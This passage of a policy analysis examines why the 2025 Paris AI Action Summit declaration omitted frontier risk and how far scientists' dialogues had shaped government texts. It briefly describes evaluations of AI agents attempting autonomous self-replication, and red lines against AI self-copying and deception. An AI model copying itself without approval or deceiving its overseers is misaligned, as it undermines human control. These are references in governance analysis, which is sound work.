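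The declaration's wording supports the critics' account of what changed on frontier risk and the defenders' account of what changed in the range of subjects. But the defenders also overstate what it says. Tasioulas and colleagues find commitments on work that resemble a "pro-worker" path, although the signatories promise only a network to study the effects on jobs. Tasioulas and colleagues also credit the declaration with stressing environmental responsibility in balancing trade-offs, but the signatories never acknowledge that AI growth and sustainability might conflict.

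Leslie and Galissaire's criticisms are better supported. The words "bias", "discrimination", "privacy" and "surveillance" do not appear in the declaration's text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, which mentions human rights only in describing good AI and as a subject for "global reflection". The text does mention computing power, as one of many things the public-interest platform will support. The complaint about military AI is about the summit's programme, since the declaration covers only civil uses.

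Some of the safety critics also made careless claims about the declaration. Tegmark said it "completely" ignores Bletchley, but the signatories commend that summit's role. They do leave out what governments agreed there. Mowshowitz complained that the declaration did not mention transparency or earlier commitments, but paragraph 5 mentions both. Ó hÉigeartaigh posted that, on American orders, it could not mention the UN, existential risk or AI's environmental impact. The declaration names the UN General Assembly twice and welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use, so if the US did make those demands, France fully met only the one on existential risk.

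Other disputes require evidence from outside the declaration. Whether leaving out frontier risk was negligent depends on how likely and how near the danger was, and the Report's experts disagreed about that. What the biggest companies said in Paris doesn't fit well with the suspicion that safety rules mainly serve them. Google and OpenAI asked for room to innovate, and Anthropic was the one large American developer that asked governments to enforce anything.

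## Why did frontier risk drop out of the text?

The best-documented reason the Paris declaration has nothing on frontier risk is that the French organisers wanted a summit about other things, as they said months before Donald Trump won the American presidential election. Reports of American pressure, another possible explanation, first appeared eleven days after the date on a draft that already left out frontier risk.

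The French plans explain the change of main subject well, but they explain less well why the declaration lacks even one sentence on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Other explanations could still help explain that omission, though the dates rule some of them out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | Ministers at Seoul refer to the next meeting as the "AI Action Summit" |
| 19 July 2024 | The French envoy explains why "Safety" has gone from the name |
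| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the American election |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| Late January 2025 | Nvidia's share price falls 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a new model |
| 30 January 2025 | Date on the leaked draft, which has nothing on frontier risk |
| 10 February 2025 | The Times reports American demands about the wording |
| 11 February 2025 | Vice-President Vance speaks, and the United States and Britain do not sign |

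### What the French organisers wanted

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, explained the summit's new name in July 2024 to the Washington AI Network (2024), which runs a podcast on AI policy. She said safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so stops people from "being on the front foot". She also thought people needed to see results after two summits. Her main goal was public interest AI, which meant helping countries without much of an AI industry get computing power, data and training.

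She wanted to "take stock of what has been agreed" rather than seek further voluntary commitments from companies. She doubted that a summit about frontier models or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would mean anything to most citizens, and preferred to talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with climate change. She still wanted the safety institutes to keep testing models. She thought they should publish results on matters such as privacy, but accepted that states would keep their national-security tests secret.

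Much of the Paris declaration is recognisable in this interview, including the public-interest platform and the sharing of knowledge about work. Bouverot gave the interview more than three months before the American election and said that nobody knew who would win.

The summit organiser's main project was a planned foundation. In *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*, Bello (2025) expected it to give developing countries open-source tools based on "less powerful AI systems". Someone organising a summit around such tools would have little reason to write about the dangers of the most powerful systems.

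In an interview shortly before the summit, Bouverot described the time of the Bletchley meeting, when ChatGPT was still new, as "a bit of a science fiction moment". She also said of AI escaping human control that "there's no evidence of that risk today". Transformer joined the two remarks and applied them to catastrophic risks in general, which would include biological weapons. Critics usually cite the "science fiction" remark as proof that France dismissed catastrophic risk, which goes further than what she said. Her claim about loss of control matched the International AI Safety Report's view of existing systems, but by saying "today" she avoided the harder question of the next several years.

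She used the phrase again at the opening ceremony, calling for a move "from science fiction to the real world of application of AI", according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in his commentary for RUSI, took the opening address to mean that delegates could dismiss existential risk. Her sentence does not mention existential risk, but anyone who had read her earlier interview had reason to hear it that way. Her introduction to the AI Action Summit press kit presents "a shift from science fiction to reality" as part of a plan to demystify AI for the public.

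Macron used his speech on the evening of 10 February to promote France and Europe as places to develop AI. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) announced €109 billion of private investment and explained why his audience should choose France and Europe for AI, adding, "And this is exactly what this summit is about." He promised to approve data centres as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame. He said that while a friend across the ocean said "drill, baby, drill", France could say "plug, baby, plug" because of its nuclear power. He also praised a new agreement between Peugeot, Citroën and the French developer Mistral, and urged European companies to buy European. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the transcript, although he did say that leaders would discuss "smart regulation" the next day.

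Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reports that the next day Macron again wanted to cut red tape but also said regulation was necessary, because without it people would not trust AI and might reject it.

Macron's editorial for the press kit may be the most useful document for explaining the declaration. In it he mentions risks, listing "the reliability of information, the protection of rights, and its accessibility to everyone". The first item on his list corresponds to the only risk the declaration names, which is to information integrity. He also includes "trusted" AI, "following on from" Bletchley and Seoul, among the summit's priorities, but neither the editorial nor the declaration mentions weapons or loss of control.

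Some critics suspect that Mistral helped keep frontier risk out of the declaration. Transformer points out that one of the company's co-founders, Cédric O, is a former French digital minister, and Mowshowitz and one of the posts he collects accuse the French government of repeating Mistral's talking points. France had also joined Mistral in seeking lighter rules for models like Mistral's in the EU's AI Act. None of these critics offers a draft, a message or a witness connecting the company with the declaration's wording. Mistral's influence isn't really needed to explain the omission either, since a government trying to attract €109 billion for AI has its own reasons not to dwell on the risk that AI might kill people.

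### The case for a broader summit

The French argument deserves to be judged separately from the promotion around it. The press kit describes three problems with AI's development: growing inequality between those who control AI and those who only use it, the concentration of progress in a few companies, and missed chances to deal with problems such as cancer because data and projects were scattered. It adds that AI's energy needs in 2026 might be ten times those of 2023. None of these concerns depends on forecasts about superhuman machines, and a summit limited to frontier safety would have left most of them out.

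The Bletchley summit had drawn this criticism from the start, including from Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president. On its opening day she gave a speech in London about an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "Is that not existential for him?" Bouverot therefore had some grounds for saying that France was following a change in the global conversation and had not caused it.

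She also had support from people who know the technology well. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that governance should "lead with science, not science fiction", nearly the same slogan as on the banners in the Grand Palais. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that "AI safety" had always been a vague term, which politicians adopted because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction and afraid to dismiss them, and the phrase could also cover cybersecurity and disinformation. On this view, dropping it would allow a more honest discussion of real risks.

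European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen treated safety as work already under way. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said that past summits had focused on "laying the groundwork for AI safety" and that this one was about action.

A broader agenda can still include frontier risk, and the French plans partly did. The press kit says the summit's results will address "identifying and controlling the serious risks" of malicious use, as well as AI's effect on cybersecurity. It also announces an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts would practise handling a cyber crisis. McDermid (2025), in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, recalls speaking on a panel at the Grand Palais about trust, governance and the companies' commitments. Bouverot told the French Tech Journal that "we need to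 do everything we can to mitigate the risks".

The organisers therefore had misuse on their programme but left it out of the declaration. The text was being cut in nearly every area, and they may have cared too little about misuse to keep it. Or somebody may have objected to it.

### The reported American demands

Pressure from the United States is the obvious explanation. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary, The Times reported on 10 February that Washington had insisted that the declaration not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI, or the United Nations. Mowshowitz, who reproduced Ó hÉigeartaigh's post about the demands, blamed the American delegation. On 14 February, Torchio listed the same three objections as fact without giving a source.

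These accounts probably all rest on one newspaper report. None of the three later writers names an American official, quotes a document or, most importantly, says when Washington made its demands.

Neither the leaked draft of 30 January nor the final text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada mentions existential risk, while both mention the environment and the UN. If the United States made its demands after 30 January, France rejected those about the environment and the UN, and the one about existential risk required no change.

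This doesn't rule out American influence. Trump had been in office for ten days by 30 January, and his officials could have objected by then, or his advisers before he took office. An earlier draft contained more on safety, including the sentence about monitoring companies' commitments, and no public evidence shows who asked for that sentence's removal. The French drafters may also have guessed what the new administration would dislike, though it would then be odd that they kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title. When Transformer published the draft, it already doubted that the Americans would sign, because of the language on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability.

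A late American veto could also have stopped another government from putting frontier risk back into the text in the last days, and a comparison of drafts would not show this. That would at least explain why Washington objected to something the draft did not contain. It is only a possibility, because no government has said publicly that it tried.

The demands themselves are believable. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also heard that the Americans disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and the environment. A year later, at the New Delhi summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams. An administration with that view would want the UN out of the Paris declaration. But Washington did not get its way on the UN, which makes it harder to argue that France left out frontier risk because Washington told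 it to.

### Vance's argument

JD Vance's speech on 11 February came too late to affect the declaration's wording, so it is better evidence of what the American government thought than of why the text left out frontier risk. The speech also contains an argument that its critics tend to skip.

Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) lists his four main points from the transcript. He said the United States would keep its lead and be the "partner of choice" for other countries. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He said American AI must stay free of ideological bias and not become a tool of censorship. He also said AI should create jobs for American workers and would never replace them.

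To support the point about regulation, he argued that established companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and new ones can't, so when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the company will gain. According to Hallam, he said that the EU's privacy law and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, imposed compliance costs that small firms could not bear. He accepted that the internet should be safe for children, but thought it quite different to stop adults from reading opinions that a government considers misinformation.

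The rest of Vance's argument was about rivals. He warned that cheap technology from authoritarian states, evidently meaning China, would let a foreign master into a country's information systems. If the danger is that the wrong government will lead in AI, slowing down one's own companies increases it. That reasoning underlies the most quoted line of the speech, that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

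The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised Vance's speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", in which people may build things without first proving them harmless. Vance put the burden of proof on whoever wants to regulate, while the scientists at Ditchley, Beijing and Venice had demanded that developers carry it by making a safety case.

The weakest part of Vance's argument is his claim about established companies. Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all consistently opposed the relevant rules, in public and in private. He offers no evidence of their private opposition, but what Google and OpenAI said in Paris fits his account better than Vance's. Vance also never addressed the possibility that a system could be dangerous whichever country built it. He spoke only of things that "could be conceived as dangerous, like AI",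 and of the disadvantages of holding back.

Vance's speech only partly explains why the United States refused to sign. The declaration regulates nothing, and its priorities include two of his concerns, avoiding market concentration and creating good conditions for work. Washington gave no formal reason on the day, but The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders’ declaration* (2025) reports that the Americans had raised concerns about the wording, which included the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". Worldcrunch thought the words mattered less than the worldview behind them.

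France and the United States hardly disagreed about frontier risk. CSIS observes that Vance clearly agreed with Macron in playing down risks and promoting investment. They disagreed about the UN, the environment and European law. France had apparently already decided to leave frontier risk out, so the United States would have had little reason to use a threat to secure the omission.

### Britain's refusal to sign

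Britain officially objected that the declaration contained too little about danger, nearly the reverse of the American objection. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

The complaint about security fits the text, which mentions no threat to any state. Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, told Isle of Wight Radio he thought the text left out the risks of AI helping hackers, AI systems that "run wild" on the internet, and AI helping terrorists who want biological weapons. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The complaint about governance is vaguer, since a government could ask for practical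 clarity whether it wants a stronger or a weaker UN role.

Not everyone believed the explanation. Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance, in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), thought Britain was probably afraid that the Americans would stop working with its AI institutes. Earlier that day, the spokesman had said only that Britain would sign initiatives in its national interests, and the more specific reasons came later. Ground News reports that Alex Norris, a British minister, denied that the government was simply following the United States. Britain did not boycott the summit, and eWeek reports that it signed a separate agreement.

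Britain may have refused to sign both because it found the text empty and because it saw no reason to annoy Washington over it. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the British AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft said "effectively nothing" and that Britain should strongly consider refusing if the Americans did. Campos and Touzet, writing for RUSI, interpreted the refusal more generously, as a possible willingness to defend what Bletchley had started.

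A few days later Britain renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Both sides have used this as evidence. A government mainly worried about national security would choose the new name, but so would one that had just heard the American vice-president mock talk of safety, so the change doesn't show which motive was stronger.

Britain's refusal to sign was a reaction to the declaration, so it cannot have caused the omission of frontier risk. What British negotiators did in December and January could have affected the text. Britain had started the summits and had the best reason to insist on a sentence about frontier risk, but there is no public sign that its negotiators proposed one. If they did and were overruled, the government could easily have answered its critics by saying so.

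### DeepSeek, investment and a longer guest list

DeepSeek's freely available model showed that a Chinese company could come close to the leading American ones. Mowshowitz thinks the resulting panic made people give up on voluntary restraint, because someone had apparently already abandoned it. The panic may well have hardened attitudes in Paris. But it came far too late to explain the summit's name, its programme or Bouverot's main goal, and it reached the stock market only days before the date on the leaked draft.

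Competition for investment had been building for longer. Landi (2025), in *‘Long live AI’: Macron pitches France as place to build AI*, describes Macron using the summit to attract companies that might otherwise go to Britain, the United States or China. The French organisers hoped to make Europe a credible contender in an industry dominated by the United States and China, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Campos and Touzet list sums that governments and companies had announced by then, including $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project and $137 billion from the Bank of China. Macron told investors that, relative to the country's size, France's total was on the same scale as the American one. By his own account, attracting investment was his main aim for the summit, so it is best seen as part of the French motive.

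The guest list is a more independent cause. According to CSIS, Bletchley was limited to 100 people from about 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS thinks the larger number made agreement much harder. Many of the new participants had other worries. Nicolás Grossman, also of the Global Center on AI Governance, told New America that countries in the Global South need AI for urgent economic and social problems while a few large powers and companies dominate the field. He thought the summit missed its chance to deal with inequality between countries. Lalani wanted future declarations to be more specific about poorer countries' problems and to include more commitments that those countries had initiated.

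However, neither man asked for the declaration to leave out severe risks, and Lalani took the number of signatures as a sign that most of the world is aware of AI's dangers. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. Large meetings tend to produce vague promises, which explains why the Paris declaration has no plan for risk thresholds. The size of the meeting doesn't explain why the declaration has no sentence describing the risks, unless a government objected to one, and only the US government reportedly did.

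### The causes in order of evidence

1. French priorities have by far the strongest evidence. The name, the envoy's interview and the main project all predate the American election, and the president's own list of risks leaves out the same dangers as the declaration.
2. Competition for investment comes next, because Macron openly described it as the purpose of the summit. It explains why the host preferred not to talk about danger, though no document connects it with a particular sentence.
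3. The long guest list probably weakened the commitments. There is little reason to think that it removed the description of frontier risk.
4. American pressure is plausible but rests on one newspaper report, and the draft of 30 January counts against it as the cause of the final wording. A dated draft from before Trump took office that did describe frontier risk would move it up to second place, or even first.
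5. Mistral's influence and the shock of DeepSeek have only circumstantial support, and DeepSeek also came too late to shape the programme.
6. British conduct comes last. Britain may have failed to defend the subject it had introduced, but nothing suggests that it wanted frontier risk left out.

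## How deep had the scientists' influence been before Paris?

By February 2025 scientists from the dialogues had met senior officials, and some of their ideas had appeared in government texts. But no public evidence shows that the dialogues changed what any government wrote or did. The summits did much more than the dialogues to bring about the company safety frameworks and the safety institutes, which outlasted the Paris declaration.

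### How to test for influence

A dialogue influenced a government if one of the government's texts or actions would have been different without it. A resemblance between their statements can't show this by itself, because both sides may have got an idea from the same place. In July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. That month China's ambassador also told the council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng later signed the Ditchley statement, which called for shutdown procedures. China's government had already taken this position before the scientists met, so a later Chinese speech about stopping AI would not by itself show that they had persuaded it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a non-profit that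 campaigns for international agreement on AI, quotes both 2023 speeches.

A claim of influence is therefore convincing only if the dialogue came early enough, somebody took its ideas to the officials, and the officials were unlikely to get them elsewhere. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because few people worked on frontier risk in 2023 and the same names keep turning up. Zeng, for example, had signed two open letters on the subject before he went to Ditchley.

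### Ditchley and the Bletchley Declaration

The Ditchley statement came out the day before the Bletchley summit, probably too late to change the declaration. But the scientists had finished their meeting on 20 October, which left about eleven days for private conversations with officials. The meeting's aims included informing "intergovernmental processes", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. One signatory, Sana Khareghani, had run the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and would have known which officials to contact, but there is no public sign that she or anyone else contacted them.

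The British government had its own sources. A ministerial statement of 9 November, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), credits demonstrations by the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and a discussion paper with showing participants how urgent the risks were. It also mentions feedback from hundreds of people and organisations in Britain, but not Ditchley. The omission proves little, since ministers seldom thank everyone who advised them, but the other sources show that officials could have learned about misuse and loss of control without the dialogue.

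The Chinese government's main proposal that autumn, the Global AI Governance Initiative, is dated 20 October, the last day of the Ditchley meeting. It supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. The scientists' call for international coordination came too late to have prompted it.

### Shared wording between Beijing and Seoul

The best textual evidence of the dialogues' influence is paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement. An IDAIS red line agreed in Beijing in March 2024 rules out self-copying "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later, the ministers at the AI Seoul Summit recognised a severe risk from "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The two texts describe the same behaviour and share four consecutive words. The ministers' sentence also mentions deception, the subject of another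 Beijing red line.

But the ministers' term for the behaviour came from people who test AI models. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, define "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do four things without help:

- make money
- use it to get more computing power
- install and improve copies of itself on new machines
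- change strategy when a plan fails

Researchers at METR, a non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks, most of them much easier than replicating in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent, told to steal a student's password with a fake email, researched a different person with the same name.

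The paper came out in December 2023, but a survey from that October, *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), had already described the same twelve tasks. One of the four agents used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had given to outside testers before releasing the model.

Governments had also written about self-copying before the scientists did. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* tells developers to watch for "risks from models of making copies of themselves". The G7 leaders welcomed this code on 30 October 2023 (*Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023), a day before the Ditchley statement and more than four months before the Beijing one. All seven countries later signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

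The G7 code also provides an example of real borrowing. *Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act has the same phrase about models making copies of themselves and the same warning about a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". Whichever text came first, somebody plainly copied whole sentences from one to the other, which is much stronger evidence of borrowing than four shared words.

They are still some evidence. Neither METR's definition nor the passage in the G7 code has a condition about human approval, so the ministers must have taken it from another source, possibly the Beijing statement, or thought of it themselves. But "explicit approval" is an ordinary phrase in official writing, and anyone trying to separate a harmless test from a dangerous escape might come up with it. The ministers also left out the prohibition, so at most the Beijing statement helped them describe a risk.

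Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation working on AI safety, recommended the five Beijing red lines as a model in the ministers' session at Seoul. He mentioned deception and self-replication in particular. But the ministers adopted their statement that same day, so he almost certainly spoke too late to affect the wording.

Tse also asked for an international network to test for early warnings, and for agreed responses when a model crosses a threshold. Both proposals are in the statement the scientists signed in Venice that September, so ideas could evidently also move from a summit to a dialogue.

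### Claims of influence

The boldest claim comes from Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four convenors, whom the organisers quote in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He said at Venice that "many governments", including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a source for their policies and regulations. As a former president of Baidu, he may well know things about Chinese policy that outsiders don't. But he named no policy or regulation, and he was praising a project he had helped to found.

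The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, writes in its 2025 report on AI governance that statements such as those from Ditchley and Beijing "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". The report doesn't identify the negotiations or what changed in them, so the ITU's position as an outside body does little to strengthen the claim. The footnote cites the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, which is mainly about promising topics for future talks between the United States and China.

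In the next sentence the ITU says that dialogues have worked on best practices for compute thresholds, model registration and risk evaluation. It cites the paper by Guest and colleagues, which it dates to April 2025. The paper actually came out on the same day as the Ditchley statement, so it can't be evidence of what the dialogues achieved after that statement.

The ITU also cites the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. This was the closest the two governments had come to a shared red line before Paris, but nuclear launch decisions are not among the five Beijing red lines, and the ITU doesn't credit the dialogues with the agreement.

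### Meetings with officials

Bengio had the best access to governments of anyone in the dialogues. Britain appointed him to chair the International AI Safety Report two days after the Ditchley statement came out. The ministerial statement describes him as a pioneer and Turing Award winner, and he would have been an obvious candidate even if he had not gone to Ditchley. As chair he had regular contact with officials from 30 countries, which was better access than IDAIS could offer. His advice to governments in that role was scientists' influence in a broad sense, but most of it would have reached them without the dialogues.

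The Beijing meeting is a better candidate, because the dialogue itself brought scientists and officials together. The senior Chinese officials who heard the red lines there "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organisers' own account, and it names one of the company heads at the meeting, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, but none of the officials. The enthusiasm may also have been politeness towards famous guests, and the account mentions no promise to act.

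At Venice, policy experts and former heads of state joined for the second half, after the scientists had worked on the statement. They had access to ministers but no longer made decisions themselves. The officials who signed dialogue statements while in office are more relevant. Two came from Singapore's public AI bodies. Another, Karine Perset of the OECD, signed at Ditchley and later presented the OECD's survey on risk thresholds in Paris. It is hard to tell how much the dialogues contributed to that survey. Perset had heard the scientists discuss dangerous capabilities, but ministers at Seoul had also just planned to work on thresholds, which gave the OECD a reason to run a survey whoever headed its AI division.

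### The safety frameworks companies promised in Seoul

At the time of the Paris summit, the most visible result of the earlier summits was a pledge by companies. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), sixteen developers promised that by the Paris summit they would publish a framework for handling severe risks, and four more joined later. Bengio called the pledge an important step but said regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

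METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by March 2025, the month after the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight had conditions for halting a model's deployment, and seven had conditions for halting its development. These thresholds and conditions resemble what the scientists wanted, except that the companies assess themselves.

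Publishing a document did not always satisfy the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept it. The group's tracker listed six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as having fallen short, according to the ITU.

Mistral had published nothing. Wildeford complained that nobody seemed to care, and thought this showed the weakness of voluntary commitments, which work only if people shame companies into keeping them. METR's later list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still includes Mistral among six companies without a framework. Zhipu AI is another of the six, although its chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines. Zhipu's head had therefore agreed with the scientists in public, but the company failed to keep a weaker promise of its own.

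These frameworks originated outside the dialogues. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September, a month before the Ditchley meeting. The British government then published an overview of safety practices before Bletchley, and seven companies responded by publishing their policies, according to the ministerial statement. The summits added a shared pledge and a deadline. Wildeford lists Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI as having made new commitments in the run-up to Paris, which suggests that the deadline prompted slower companies to act. The Paris declaration merely "notes" the pledge, but without a summit some of these frameworks would probably have come later or never.

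### The network of safety institutes

The network of safety institutes may look like a success for the dialogues. At Ditchley, the scientists called for "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions". Seven months later, in the Seoul Declaration published by the Australian government, leaders supported creating safety institutes and promised to build networks between them. An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent published by the UK government, set out how ten countries and the EU would cooperate on safety science.

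A simpler explanation is that governments with new testing bodies had good practical reasons to share methods and divide up the work. Britain launched its institute at Bletchley, and the ministerial statement already describes it as working "in partnership with countries around the world". According to the statement, companies had also agreed to work with other countries' institutes, including the American one. The British and American institutes signed a partnership in April 2024, before the Seoul summit.

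The Seoul network also lacks the most distinctive feature of the dialogues, Chinese involvement. China did not sign the Seoul Statement of Intent. Many people in Western capitals were calling for safety institutes, but IDAIS could show that leading Chinese scientists wanted cooperation too. By the time the scientists at Venice urged states to encourage safety institutes, in the statement published by IDAIS, governments had already started setting them up.

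Cooperation between the institutes did not depend on the Paris declaration, which does not mention them. In June 2025 Canada made an agreement with Britain that linked its new institute to British testing work, according to the ITU.

### New bodies in France and China

The dialogues had no visible influence on the creation of France's new institute, INESIA. Nobody from a French institution had signed the dialogues' statements before Paris, whereas France had signed the Seoul Statement of Intent and was about to host a summit. India, which had also had no signatories, launched an institute too. Both institutes mainly connect existing bodies, so even the summits' effect was modest.

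The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the best evidence of the dialogues' influence. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, who helped convene them, Yi Zeng, who signed the statement at Ditchley, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar who took part in Beijing and Venice. CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says CnAISDA first appeared at the Paris summit. MIRI dates the association's founding to June, perhaps because the article MIRI cites came out that month. In July 2025 an official of China's main economic planning agency said CnAISDA's members had set it up "with the support of the government", the first time an official had confirmed this in public.

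Those three men probably brought what they had heard in the dialogues into their new jobs. But all three were senior figures in Chinese AI and likely choices anyway, and Zeng at least had been worried about extinction before the dialogues began. The association follows the form of the institutes that Bletchley had inspired, and China launched it at a summit, where it needed a counterpart to them. The summits explain why China created such a body, though the dialogues may have helped shape what its leaders want from it and perhaps how easily they can talk to foreign colleagues.

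### Was the influence shallow?

A sceptic can build a strong case from these examples that the scientists' influence was shallow. They had prestige and good access, but governments took from their statements only what they could have got from METR, the G7 or their own advisers. Governments ignored the more demanding proposals, such as registration and mandatory shutdown, even when the host was sympathetic. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) supports meetings between scientists but warns that policymakers can "co-opt, re-frame or even blame" independent experts. On this reading, governments welcomed the scientists while they wanted summits about safety, and could ignore them without consequence once their priorities changed.

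The best reply is that judging the dialogues by what would have happened without them underrates their influence when many people are pushing in the same direction. METR, the G7 and the Beijing scientists all warned about AI systems copying themselves. If any one of them had kept quiet, the ministers at Seoul would still have heard the warning from the others. By that test, none of the three influenced the ministers, though together they very likely did.

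Supporters can add that influencing wording was never the main aim of the dialogues. Guest and colleagues had hoped the dialogues would make it harder for American and Chinese actors to believe that the other side did not care about safety. Such an effect would be slow and mostly private, and it would appear in China before it appeared in a summit declaration.

Some later events in China fit this reply. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines for self-replication, deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, which covers most of the Beijing list. The laboratory then tested 18 models against it. Also in July, some of the laboratory's researchers signed the statement from the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai. Hinton and Yao discussed safety with Shanghai's party secretary, one of the 24 Politburo members, shortly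 before the city's annual AI conference. The series continued despite the loss of attention in Paris, with a fifth dialogue in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

This evidence does not settle how deep the scientists' influence had been before Paris. Concordia AI itself compares the Shanghai framework to those of companies abroad, which had used similar thresholds for nearly two years. These developments also all came after Paris. They could be the delayed result of earlier meetings, but supporters of that explanation need to say which later Chinese decisions would count against it, because otherwise it could account for any decision.

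Drafts of the Seoul Ministerial Statement would be the most useful evidence. If the phrase "without explicit human approval" was in a draft written before 10 March 2024, the Beijing statement cannot be its source. If a delegation proposed the phrase later and had the scientists' text available, the dialogues influenced at least one sentence that 27 countries signed. For China, CnAISDA's founding papers, or an official willing to name a regulation that changed, would show whether Zhang's claim is true.

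Another test, which doesn't require secret papers, is whether a government adopted a proposal that hardly anyone outside the dialogues was making, since a common source can't easily explain that. The Beijing proposal to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's AI rules comes closest, but no government had adopted it by the time of the Paris summit. The sceptics therefore have the better case for the period before Paris, at least on official texts and decisions. It is still unclear how the meetings affected the views of Chinese officials.

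## Do summit declarations follow the priorities of the host?

If a summit's declaration depends on its host, the text should change when the host changes, even if most signatories stay the same. This held through the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that does not contain the word "risk". Less than nine months later, however, Emmanuel Macron, who had hosted the Paris summit, led a new declaration about dangerous misuse and loss of control. France was the host both times, so the host's nationality can't fully explain the difference.

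### How a host shapes a declaration

Governments become hosts mainly by volunteering. When Switzerland offered in January 2026 to hold the 2027 summit, it had already secured the money and prepared its plans in "close collaboration with India", the next host, according to *AI Summit 2027* (2026), a press release from the Swiss communications office (OFCOM). A government is more likely to volunteer if it has something to promote, so most hosts probably start with an agenda.

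The host chooses the summit's name. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, South Korea an AI Seoul Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit, and the 2027 meeting is to be the Geneva AI Summit. The host also decides whom to invite, and the guest list grew more than tenfold between Bletchley and Paris.

A host's control of the programme can weaken promises made to an earlier host. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to present their safety frameworks in Paris. CSIS reports that many had written frameworks by then but that none presented one at the Paris summit, where they talked about innovation and showed off new products.

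The host's most important power over a declaration's wording is writing the first draft. On 10 February 2026, eight days before the New Delhi summit opened, EU officials sent member states a "revised" draft of the declaration. The draft, published as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text apart from small corrections and the list of countries. Dozens of governments then endorsed the text, which opens with a Sanskrit motto and uses the host's own vocabulary to divide the summit's work into seven "Chakras" and three "Sutras".

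A host cannot make anyone sign, as France found in Paris when the United States and Britain refused. If it wants every important signature, it has to leave out whatever a reluctant government won't accept.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

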